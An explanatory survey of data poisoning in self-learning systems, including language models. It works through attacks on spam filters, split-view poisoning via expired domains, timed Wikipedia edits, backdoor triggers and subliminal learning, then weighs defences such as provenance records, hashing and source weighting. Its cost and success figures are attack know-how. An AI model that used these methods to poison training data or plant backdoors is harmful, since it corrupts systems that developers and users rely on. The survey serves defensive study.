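# Protecting self-learning systems from manipulation through data of unknown reliability

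## What it means to learn from sources nobody has vetted

A self-learning system is a computer system that updates its parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), its memory or its reference material from incoming data without a person approving each item. Many spam filters work this way. So do large language models, the programs behind chatbots, when their developers train them on text gathered from across the web. Developers build such systems because conditions change faster than people can write rules for them, and because there is too much data for people to read. But whoever supplies the data can influence what the system learns. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that in security software, the adaptability that makes learning useful is also a vulnerability.

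NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this sort to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms.

### How the data gets in

Data reaches a self-learning system by four routes. One is periodic retraining, in which the operator gathers data for a week or a year and then fits the model again. Operators of industrial plants retrain the software that detects cyberattacks on their machinery this way, because normal sensor readings drift over time. NIST points out that an attacker can exploit this practice by imitating the signals of a corrupted sensor while the operator is collecting data. The retrained detector then treats such signals as normal, and a real attack goes unnoticed.

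A continually updated system adjusts itself slightly with every item or small batch that arrives, as a news feed might after each click, so there is no natural moment to check the data before it learns from them.

A retrieval system answers a question by looking up documents and composing a response from them, without changing the model's parameters. An operator can change the information it uses by replacing a file, and so can anyone else who can edit the files.

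The remaining route is saved memory and feedback. An assistant may store notes on conversations and read them later, so a false note can keep shaping answers long after the conversation that produced it. An agent, a language model that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code, takes in the result of each step before the next one. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which gives every rater a small influence on what the model learns.

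### Where it comes from

A source is anyone or anything that supplies the data, such as a website, an account, a sensor, a contractor, or another model. Web pages and incoming mail are obvious sources, but others are easier to overlook.

A careful, reputable site owner may still publish whatever visitors type in the comments, so a developer who trusts a page because of who runs it may be trusting text that someone else wrote. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They acknowledge that this figure may overstate how many pages an attacker could post on, since some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't reveal.

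Public code repositories accept text from nearly anyone. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, placed text in repositories that later became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. Some malware classifiers are similarly exposed because they learn from files that strangers submit to threat-intelligence platforms. An agent's tools are another source, since the search results and web pages it opens go straight into the material it works from.

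Unvetted sources also include text written by machines. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of generative AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. A crawler tarpit serves an endless maze of generated pages to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth. A data-poisoning service serves text and code that reads normally but is deliberately wrong. The study found 564 distinct documents from three such installations in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. These are tiny quantities relative to the size of either collection, but they got in through ordinary crawling.

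Some datasets store web addresses rather than the content itself, so anyone who buys an expired domain can choose what later downloads retrieve from it. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that controlling 0.01% of a large image dataset this way would cost about $60.

### Poisoning, and what is not poisoning

Poisoning means placing data where a system will learn from it, in order to change its behaviour. NIST uses the word more narrowly, for interference during training, and classes tampering with the documents a system reads at answer time separately, as indirect prompt injection. That division suits a model whose training ends before anyone uses it, but it fits less well when a system saves notes, looks things up and retrains on its own history, because the same planted paragraph might affect it through any of these.

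The amount of poisoned data can be given as a poison count, the number of poisoned items, or as a poison rate, their share of all the data. Ten poisoned pages among a thousand make a rate of 1%, while the same ten among a billion make a rate of 0.000001%. The rate also depends on the unit, since a few very long poisoned pages can be a negligible share of all pages but a large share of the words. Graf and colleagues use a token poison rate, the fraction of training tokens (words or pieces of words) that come from poisoned examples.

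Some attackers want to make a system worse at everything, while others want to plant one behaviour and leave the rest intact. Banerjee and Aarne call these sabotage and subversion, and NIST similarly distinguishes availability attacks from targeted and backdoor attacks. The difference matters to a defender because routine accuracy measurements reveal general damage but often miss a single planted behaviour.

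A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. NIST traces the first backdoor poisoning to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier then misclassified any picture that carried the patch. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people would discover it by accident. The attacker also needs access twice, first to poison the training data and later to present the trigger or have someone else present it.

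A planted behaviour does not have to be hidden, however. Graf and colleagues used no trigger when they trained models on invented comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured which one the models preferred in new questions. An attacker with this aim wants the behaviour to appear as often as possible and relies on it passing for an ordinary opinion.

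Data can be bad even when nobody is attacking the system. People mislabel things, sensors fail, and web pages go out of date. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) reviews studies in which further training on harmless but unusual examples weakened a language model's safety training about as much as deliberately harmful examples did. It attributes such failures to poor curation, which covers the extraction, deduplication and filtering of raw data before training. A defender who looks only at the damaged model might not be able to tell whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

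Honest error and manipulation still call for different thinking. Many learning methods assume that their training data and the data they meet later come from the same distribution, and honest error usually leaves that assumption roughly true. Barreno and colleagues argue that an attacker with some control over either set of data can easily break it. Honest mistakes also tend to vary and partly cancel out, whereas a manipulator chooses errors that add up and switches to new ones when the old ones stop working. Even so, intent can be hard to judge. The operator of a tarpit may only want to drive crawlers away, and the page that ended up in FineWeb may be a by-product.

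### Describing an attacker

Three questions are enough to describe any attacker: what can they write to, what do they know, and what do they want?

An attacker rarely controls everything a system learns from, and may control only a small share of the data, or the content of an item but not its label. The attacker's knowledge also varies. In a white-box attack, the attacker fully knows the data, the model and its settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and uses the system as any customer would. Gray-box attacks cover the many cases in between. Barreno and colleagues follow a common rule in computer security and prefer to overestimate what the attacker has. The attacker's goal can range from causing broad damage to changing a single answer.

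Graf and colleagues describe an attacker with little access or knowledge, who can post comments on the web like anyone else. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and never sees the training data or the code, but can test text on publicly released filtering tools. The goal is to make future models either repeat certain claims to users or work less well. An employee of the company that trains the model would have very different access and knowledge, and a protection that stops one of these attackers might do nothing about the other.

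### The spam filter

The Bayesian spam filter of the 2000s was an early case of a learner whose opponents wrote much of its training data. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes the method. Each user sorts old mail into two piles with two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. The filter counts how often each word occurs in each pile and turns the counts into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. When new mail arrives, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, combines those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and treats the message as spam if the result exceeds 0.9. Graham had written rules by hand for about six months before trying this, and he found that the counts picked up clues he had missed, such as the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

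He was hopeful because the filter would change along with the spam. If spammers misspelled a word, the misspelling would soon become stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. He also argued that even spammers who knew exactly how the filter worked would have to make their mail look like the user's ordinary mail, which would leave little room for a sales pitch.

That answer covers getting past the filter but not corrupting what it learns. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this second kind of attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter of the same family. The paper assumes an organisation that retrains its filter periodically, for example every week, on all the email its staff receive. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore add to its training data.

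The weakness lies in the scoring. Leaving aside a smoothing step, SpamBayes gives a word the score

$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

where $s$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. Take an invented case with 5,000 messages of each kind, in which "invoice" appears in 10 spam messages and 90 legitimate ones. Then $s$ is 0.2%, $h$ is 1.8%, and the score is 0.10, which counts in a message's favour. Now a hundred more spam messages arrive, all containing the word. The share $s$ rises to about 2.2% and the score to about 0.55, so that "invoice" has become faint evidence of spam. An attack message can carry a great many ordinary words and shift all their scores together.

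Nelson and colleagues ran the experiment on a public archive of real email. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. This benefits spammers because users who turn the filter off see all the spam. A second attack targeted a single message that the victim was expected to receive, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

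The paper qualifies its 1% figure by noting that the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, or over 85% of all tokens. An administrator who looked at message length would probably have noticed. Checking the labels would not have helped, because every attack message was correctly labeled "spam" and the filter still learned the wrong lesson from them.

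By 2008, spam filter developers had lost some of their early confidence. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008), a filter developer himself, recalled that most of his colleagues had expected Bayesian filters to fight spam for them, and complained that machine learning had become a cat-and-mouse game with spammers.

### Ten reports

Suppose a defender has to choose how to combine ten sources' reports of the same quantity. Nine sources report 10, and one lies and reports 1,000. The mean is (9 × 10 + 1,000) / 10 = 109, which is far from every report. The median, the middle value once the reports are in order, is 10. With a poison count of one and a poison rate of 10%, the liar can shift the mean by any amount but cannot change the median.

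The median also fails once half the reports are false. With four liars it is still 10, but with five it jumps to 505, halfway between 10 and 1,000. Reaching that point may be easy if accounts are free. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent sources. If the lone liar opens nine more accounts, ten of the nineteen reports give 1,000, and the median becomes 1,000. The odd report may also be the true one. If the numbers are water levels and the tenth gauge is the only one below a burst dam, a system that relies on the median will miss the flood.

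Defenders differ over what to do about the tenth report. Some check where it came from, and whether anyone altered it on the way, before the system learns from it. Others weight each report by how reliable its source has been, or examine the reports themselves and remove those that seem suspicious. Defenders who prefer the median expect some bad data to get through, so they limit how far any one item can move the result. Still others test how the trained system behaves and repair any faults they find.

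## The case for checking where data came from

An attacker can keep rewriting a poisoned item until it resembles the legitimate data around it, but someone else usually controls the record of where the item came from. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, imagine a criminal who corrupts a credit card company's fraud detector by misreporting transactions. The criminal can lie about many details of a transaction but can't change which account it appears on.

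Provenance is the record of where a data item came from, when it was collected and what has happened to it since. The main argument for checking it is that a defender with a reliable record can reject any item whose origin or handling nobody can vouch for, even if its content looks normal. A defender who judges items by content alone has to recognize every manipulated item, however well it is disguised.

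The case for checking where data came from is strongest when nothing in the data looks wrong. In subliminal learning, a language model with some trait writes harmless text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text acquires the trait. Banerjee and Aarne note that this works only when both models derive from the same base model, and they know of no technique that detects it in the data. They therefore want developers to record which model generated each piece of synthetic (machine-written) training data. With that record, a developer can find every sample written by a model that shares a base with the one being trained, and set those samples aside even if they look harmless.

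### What each kind of record proves

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any file into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one pixel or comma produces a completely different hash, and designers build these functions so that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. If a publisher lists a file's hash and someone who downloads the file computes the same one, both have the same file. The match doesn't show who made the file or whether it was any good.

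A digital signature ties a file to a person or organisation. The signer computes it from the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly this file, but the key may have been stolen or its owner may be lying.

Timestamps are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone can type a date. They become stronger when the publisher puts the file's hash in a public append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The file must then have existed by the date of the entry, though it may be much older. A fixed snapshot, a stored copy that never changes, gives everyone the same data to check and train on. A transformation log lists every crop, filter and rewrite made to the data since collection. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such logs partly for investigators, who may discover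 poison months later and need to know which step could have introduced it.

A dataset with millions of items needs millions of hashes, and an attacker could tamper with the list of hashes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on audio data, uses a standard remedy called a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each sample together with its label, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root. The training program compares the root with the signed original before it loads any data, and stops if they differ. The number of hashes needed to prove that one sample belongs to the dataset grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and is about 20 for a million samples. But the developer builds the tree after the first processing steps, so a recording that was already poisoned when it arrived still passes the check.

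Hashing takes time, so Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved the work onto the graphics processors that do the training. Their system checked signatures orders of magnitude faster than a version that ran on ordinary processors.

A signed dataset also doesn't show whether a given model learned from it. In the scheme from *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), developers sign statements about the dataset versions, code and settings behind a model, and bind them to the exact model file. Customers can then confirm that the statements belong to the file they downloaded, but they still have to trust the developer that the statements are true. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes attempts to prove such statements. Some earlier methods certify the whole training process but require a great deal of computation, and several work only on tiny models. Others need less computation but can usually show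 only that a model did use some piece of data. The paper proposes a way to show that a model did not use it, which would help a customer worried about a particular poisoned source.

### Links that change hands

Maintainers of image datasets often publish only web addresses and captions, because there are too many images to distribute or because distributing them would carry privacy and copyright risks. The maintainer may have checked every image, but users get whatever the addresses serve on the day they download. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning, and examine what an attacker could achieve by buying expired domains.

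In 2022, researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets that list images by web address. Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, depending on the dataset, were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. By spending $1,000 on these domains, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the ten datasets, and about 0.6% in the most exposed. The $60 estimate mentioned earlier comes from the same study. Even new datasets were vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired in the meantime.

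These figures matter mainly if people still download the datasets. To check, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every visitor, and logged the requests. After excluding search engines and other unrelated traffic, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned.

They also tested such an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. They replaced 1,000 images, a poison rate of 0.00025%, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. When they instead tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsuitable, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

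Nobody seems to have actually poisoned a dataset by buying domains it links to and changing the images there. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

### Snapshots on a timetable

Language model developers rely heavily on Wikipedia, which supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early model. Anyone can edit the site, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule, and a snapshot preserves any vandalism present when the page was copied, even if an editor corrects the page soon afterwards.

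Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when the English Wikipedia snapshot would reach a given article. An attacker could therefore edit the article shortly before it was copied, an attack they call frontrunning. About 32% of the corrections they examined took more than an hour. From these two measurements, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

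The researchers calculated these shares from public edit histories because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia as a test. They expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below them. But judging by the image experiment, an attacker would need far less than 6.5%.

### Two repairs and their price

To defend against split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers publish a SHA-256 hash of every image, and that download tools discard any image that doesn't match its hash. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added the check as an option in the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

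A hash protects data only if it covers the content that could be changed and someone checks it. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images, released hashes of the web addresses and captions, which don't reveal a changed image. Two older face datasets did come with image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Strict checking also discards a great deal of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images collected by 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, had changed. Websites routinely compress, crop and resize pictures, and a hash check rejects these changes along with attacks. It would also reject a web page after someone added an advertisement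 or corrected a spelling. Perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes the check.

For Wikipedia the researchers suggest buying time for the volunteers. One option is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If vandalism survives for 2.5 hours on average and the copying takes 24, the share of articles protected against a randomly timed edit is

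$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 89.5\%$$

The other option is to hold back the snapshot and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Extending the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither option does much to stop an attacker who picks articles few people watch or makes edits that look correct to a human reader.

### Using origins to find poison

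So far the record has served only to show that data is unchanged. Baracaldo and colleagues use it to find the poison itself, in a system that learns from many devices or accounts. Their filter works as follows:

1. Group the untrusted data by some feature of its origin, such as the sensor, the user account or the version of a device's software.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except one group.
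3. Test both models on a trusted reference set, a small body of data that someone has checked.
4. If the model does better without the group, discard the group. Then repeat with the next one.

Grouping data by source makes poisoned data easier to detect. One bad item among thousands barely affects a model's accuracy, but all the data from a compromised sensor together may affect it a lot. Grouping also saves work, because the defender retrains the model once per group. An earlier method, Reject on Negative Impact, has to retrain at least once per item.

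A second version is for when no trusted data exists. The defender splits every group in half, trains on one set of halves and tests on the other. When judging a group, the defender also leaves that group out of the test data, so that a dishonest source can't influence its own evaluation. In a small simulation with 200 honest points and 30 poisoned ones, removing the poisoned points from only the training data lowered the measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the filter would have kept them. Removing them from the test data as well raised accuracy to 93%.

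The main experiments used trusted data and simulated devices. With two dishonest devices out of twelve, the filter needed about 120 trusted items before it improved on having no defence, and with 280 it came close to the result of removing all the poison. Baracaldo and colleagues then varied the share of devices under the attacker's control. These are their average accuracies when each device supplied 50 items:

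| Dishonest devices | No defence | Filter by origin | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 40% | 50.0% | 73.8% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 92.4% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The model was choosing between two classes, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. In most rows, the filter made an otherwise useless model usable, but it made the model slightly worse when the attacker controlled only a tenth of the devices. The likely reason is false positives, since wrongly discarding a group removes everything a legitimate device has sent. In another run, with 100 items per device, the filter stopped helping once the attacker controlled half the devices.

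These results assume that the attacker can't forge the records or control every source, and that the sources don't collude. Each device in the experiments was either wholly honest or wholly dishonest, which suits a method that keeps or drops whole groups. A Sybil attacker could spread poisoned data across hundreds of accounts so that no single group made a visible difference. The attacker in this study also wanted to lower overall accuracy, and the comparison in step 4 would probably miss a backdoor. The models were small enough to retrain many times, but it would be impractical to retrain a large language model once for every website it learned from.

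### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *AI Data Security*, which recommends most of the tools described above. It advises organisations to keep a signed, append-only ledger of where data came from and how it has changed. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision, using signature standards meant to withstand quantum computers. A cropped or resized image should go in the ledger as a new entry with a note of the change. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the data.

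The guidance covers both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks and recommends the same remedies. It adds that curators should periodically download their own lists again to see what has changed, and that buyers of data or models should consider demanding a certificate that the supplier knows of no compromised data. A supplier who never checked could truthfully sign such a certificate, so its value depends on how thoroughly the supplier searched.

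The agencies are much less confident in their advice on data gathered by crawling the open web. No one holds an original version to hash, and no trusted editor reviews the changes. The agencies call judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient", and suggest accepting a claim, such as the caption of an image, only when many different websites carry it. They tell organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until better infrastructure exists, advice that few developers of large language models could follow literally.

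Banerjee and Aarne discuss some of the same issues for the most advanced models. They want developers to record the origin of synthetic data and a stable address and timestamp for each item of web data, and to be especially suspicious of data bought from outside contractors. They would also like a full record of training, including which batch of data produced each update to the model, but concede that storing it would be a major bottleneck.

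### How far developers follow it

None of this advice is compulsory. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), says only that government agencies and infrastructure operators "are encouraged" to review the guidance. Banerjee and Aarne say developers don't adopt many such measures because the measures slow them down too much.

Public evidence of what developers do is patchy. Carlini and colleagues later added three datasets to their survey that had come out after their warning, and none had hashes. *SIEVE* (2025) cites an audit of 7,433 dataset description pages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and datasets. The audit found that only 30.9% of dataset repositories there had a description that wasn't blank. These repositories accounted for 95% of downloads, so the datasets without descriptions are mostly ones that few people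 use.

Models are harder to trace. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models on the same site, nearly all with at least one "like". They could link only about 26% to a named training dataset, even when they counted datasets declared by the models' ancestors. They mainly studied copyright notices, a simple kind of provenance. Only about 28% of models trained on datasets with complete notices kept those notices, and applications built on properly labelled models kept the models' notices about 6% of the time.

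The largest AI companies disclose little about their training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they tell the public. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though part of the drop may come from changes to the questions and to the list of companies. IBM scored 95, which suggests that low-scoring companies could disclose more and largely choose not to.

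Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 to do so for older models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement was not due to begin until 2 August 2026. The summaries serve mainly to help people enforce copyright and privacy rights. They describe sources in general terms, so an outsider couldn't use them to check whether a particular file had changed.

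Customers who follow the agencies' advice and ask where a model's data came from will often have nothing to check, because the company has published nothing about it. The company may still keep private records.

### True records of false statements

One obvious objection is that provenance shows who supplied a statement, not whether it is true. Official guidance recommends content credentials, which are signed information about the origin and edits of a picture or other file, but quotes a warning that they don't allow anyone to determine whether the content is "true". *Attestream* (2026), a system for tracking the use of data streams, has the same limit. Its ledger can prove that a customer registered the hash of a trained model, but it would also accept a meaningless hash. In the spam filter attack described earlier, a perfect record would have shown that the attack messages came from spammers,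 which was information the filter already had.

The comments that Graf and colleagues counted pose the same problem even on reputable sites, because a crawler that records only the page's address attributes a stranger's words to the site's owner. Recording who wrote each comment would be more accurate, but most sites have little more than a username, and collecting real identities would reduce contributors' privacy.

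Someone who favours provenance checks can accept all this and still argue that they make attacks harder. A system that checks hashes stops an attacker who buys an expired domain or tampers with a stored file. The attacker must instead deceive or recruit a source that the developer already accepts, or spend time becoming one. Provenance records also help after an attack is discovered, because a developer who finds one poisoned item can look up everything else from the same source. Without records, the developer has to search by content, which the attacker designed to look normal.

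Checking where data came from is more useful when the sources are known and can be inspected. The operator of a factory with twelve sensors can have every reading signed and send an engineer to inspect a device that behaves oddly. A developer who trains on the open web may learn only that a stranger wrote a page, even from a complete and accurate record of its origin.

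## The case for weighting sources by reliability

Most sources mix reliable data with unreliable data. A hospital's records may be accurate apart from some mistyped codes, and a forum full of rumours may have the only clear account of how to repair an old boiler. A developer who can only accept or reject such a source must either take in its errors or lose its useful data. With source weighting, the developer gives data from sources that have been more reliable more influence on learning.

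Suppose the defender in the example of ten reports knows that the tenth source is often wrong, and gives it 1% of the total weight. The average falls from 109 to 19.9, which is still almost double what the other nine sources report, because a small weight reduces the effect of a false report but doesn't eliminate it. Weighting works better than a median when the outlying report is true. Taking the median discards the reading from the only gauge below the burst dam, even if that gauge has been accurate for ten years, whereas a system that weights by past accuracy could raise the alarm.

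### Comparing sources with trusted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, calculate the weights using a trusted reference set. They measure how far each source departs from this set by a quantity called discrepancy. Every model the developer might end up with, such as every possible linear classifier, has an average loss (a score that rises as its predictions get worse) on the source's data and another on the reference set. The discrepancy $d_i$ of source $i$ is the largest gap between these two averages for any such model. When it is large, some model may fit the source well and the trusted data badly, and training on the source might produce that model. When it is small, each model performs about equally well on both datasets, so the source is fairly safe to learn from.

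If there are only two labels, the developer can estimate the discrepancy by flipping the labels in one dataset, merging the two datasets and training a classifier on the result. A classifier that fits the merged data well must be right about the original labels in one dataset and wrong about those in the other.

The weights $a_i$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. If $m_i$ is the number of items from source $i$, the developer chooses the weights that minimise

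$$\sum_i a_i d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{m_i}}$$

The sum on the left is small when most of the weight goes to sources with low discrepancy. The square root is small when each source's weight is proportional to the amount of data it supplies. This term discourages the developer from relying on a few items that may match the reference set by luck. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is very large, every item counts equally, and if it is zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference set. Konstantinov and Lampert derived the expression from an upper limit they proved on the final model's expected error. They choose $\lambda$ by testing on parts of the reference set.

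Take three sources that supply equal amounts of data and have discrepancies of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, and suppose that $\lambda/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.3. The developer then minimises

$$0.05a_1 + 0.10a_2 + 0.60a_3 + 0.3\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2}$$

Equal weights give 0.42, and putting everything on the best source gives 0.35. The minimum is about 0.29, with weights of about 0.56, 0.44 and 0. The source with a discrepancy of 0.10 is twice as far from the reference set as the best one, but it still gets nearly half the weight because the benefit of the extra data outweighs the small loss of quality. The worst source would get some weight only if its discrepancy fell below about 0.29.

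Konstantinov and Lampert first tried the method on Amazon reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. For each of 957 products, they used 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 100 reviews of each other product as a separate source. The average error was 28.9% with weights, 30.1% when they trained on the reference set alone, and 31.2% when they pooled everything. The gain is small, but nobody had tampered with these reviews. The sources differed only in relevance; reviews of a USB drive, for example, are of little help in classifying reviews of a novel.

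In their other experiment, they divided photographs of animals into a reference set and 59 sources of 500 images each, then deliberately corrupted some of the sources, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. They tested 85 attributes, such as whether the animal was black, with six kinds of corruption, which made 510 comparisons. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, weighting did significantly better than the reference set alone in 442 comparisons and never significantly worse. Methods that took a median across separately trained models worked reasonably well until about half the sources were corrupt, and then failed. Weighting compares the sources with the reference set rather than with one another, so it doesn't need most of them to be reliable. Some methods for learning from a single dataset also work when most of the data is bad.

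The reference set also becomes a single point of failure. Anyone who can alter it can change the weight of every source. An honest source that covers something missing from the set, such as a regional dialect, may also receive as low a weight as a dishonest one.

### Poison too rare to affect an average

A source can have an excellent score and still carry a backdoor. Imagine that it supplies a million items, of which 250 are poisoned. Each item can change a candidate model's average loss by at most a millionth of the maximum loss, so all the poisoned items together can change it by at most

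$$\frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.025\%$$

of the maximum. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, a discrepancy of 0.05 could rise to 0.05025. Chance alone can shift an error rate measured on 100 reference items by several percentage points, so nobody would notice the difference. Adjusting $\lambda$ wouldn't help either, since it changes how strongly the weights respond to a discrepancy but not the discrepancy itself. The reference set could expose the backdoor only if the trigger appeared in it, and quite often.

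Graf and colleagues note that poisoning can succeed with surprisingly few documents, even in a large dataset. In the main animal experiments, however, each corrupted source was corrupted throughout, which is the case where averaging over a source works best.

### Weights from agreement between sources

Developers without a reference set can compare the sources with one another. The classic method comes from two statisticians, Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their example was a group of anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for an operation, with no record of the right answers. The method works like this:

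1. Guess each answer from the majority view.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how often each source makes each kind of mistake.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the sources that seem accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

Computer scientists call this approach truth discovery when they apply it to conflicting claims from many sources. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) used a version of it to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages from 2.8 billion extracted facts. The software that extracted the facts sometimes misread a page, so the method had to estimate extraction errors separately from errors on the page itself.

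For a claim that is either true or false, a source that is right with probability $p$ should add $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the vote. A source that is right 90% of the time adds 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time adds 0.41. Five of the 60% sources add 2.03 in total, which is too little to outvote the 90% source, but six add 2.43, which is enough.

This arithmetic assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. If five of the six copied their claim from the remaining one, they add no evidence, yet together they still outweigh the accurate source. In the next round, the method counts the accurate source's answer as a mistake, lowers that source's weight and raises the copiers' weights. An attacker who can publish the same false claim on enough pages can exploit this without knowing anything about the system.

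Developers can look for copying. Independent sources rarely make the same unusual mistake, so shared errors suggest that one source copied another. But developers have to know which claims are errors, and an attacker can make the copies differ in unimportant details. Honest sites also often copy true statements, as newspapers do from news agencies.

Ordinary training seems to have a similar weakness, even when nobody assigns weights. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, though smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed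 a consistent false rule, the figure was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, so training did not filter out the errors. Training did favour the correct solutions somewhat when a different consistent rule corrupted only one step of each wrong solution.

### Multiplying trust scores

A developer may also know things about contributors that don't depend on what they submit, such as whether a university employs them. Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, turn such knowledge into a weight for each training item by multiplying four scores between 0 and 1:

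$$w = q \times v \times r \times T$$

The score $q$ measures how closely the change an item would make to the model resembles the changes other items would make. The rest describe how well someone has verified the data ($v$), the contributor's track record ($r$) and how recent the item is ($T$). Peer-reviewed data from a contributor with a good record might score 0.8 for both $v$ and $r$. Unverified data from someone with a poor record might score 0.1 and 0.15. If $q$ and $T$ are equal, the weights differ by a factor of

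$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.64}{0.015} \approx 43$$

One very low score is enough to suppress an item, even if nobody can find anything wrong with its content. On a dataset of 178 wines with 30% of the labels wrong, the model's error was 26.0% without a defence, 12.4% with $q$ alone and 4.6% with $q$, $v$ and $r$ multiplied together.

Another of their experiments supports the idea behind Baracaldo and colleagues' filter, that a bad source is easier to spot than a single bad item. Four of ten contributors supplied wrong labels. Scoring whole contributors improved the model 1.3 times as much as scoring each item separately when the errors were obvious, and 5.3 times as much when they were plausible. The description of this experiment is slightly puzzling because its examples of plausible errors are pairs such as cat and dog, while the dataset contains handwritten digits.

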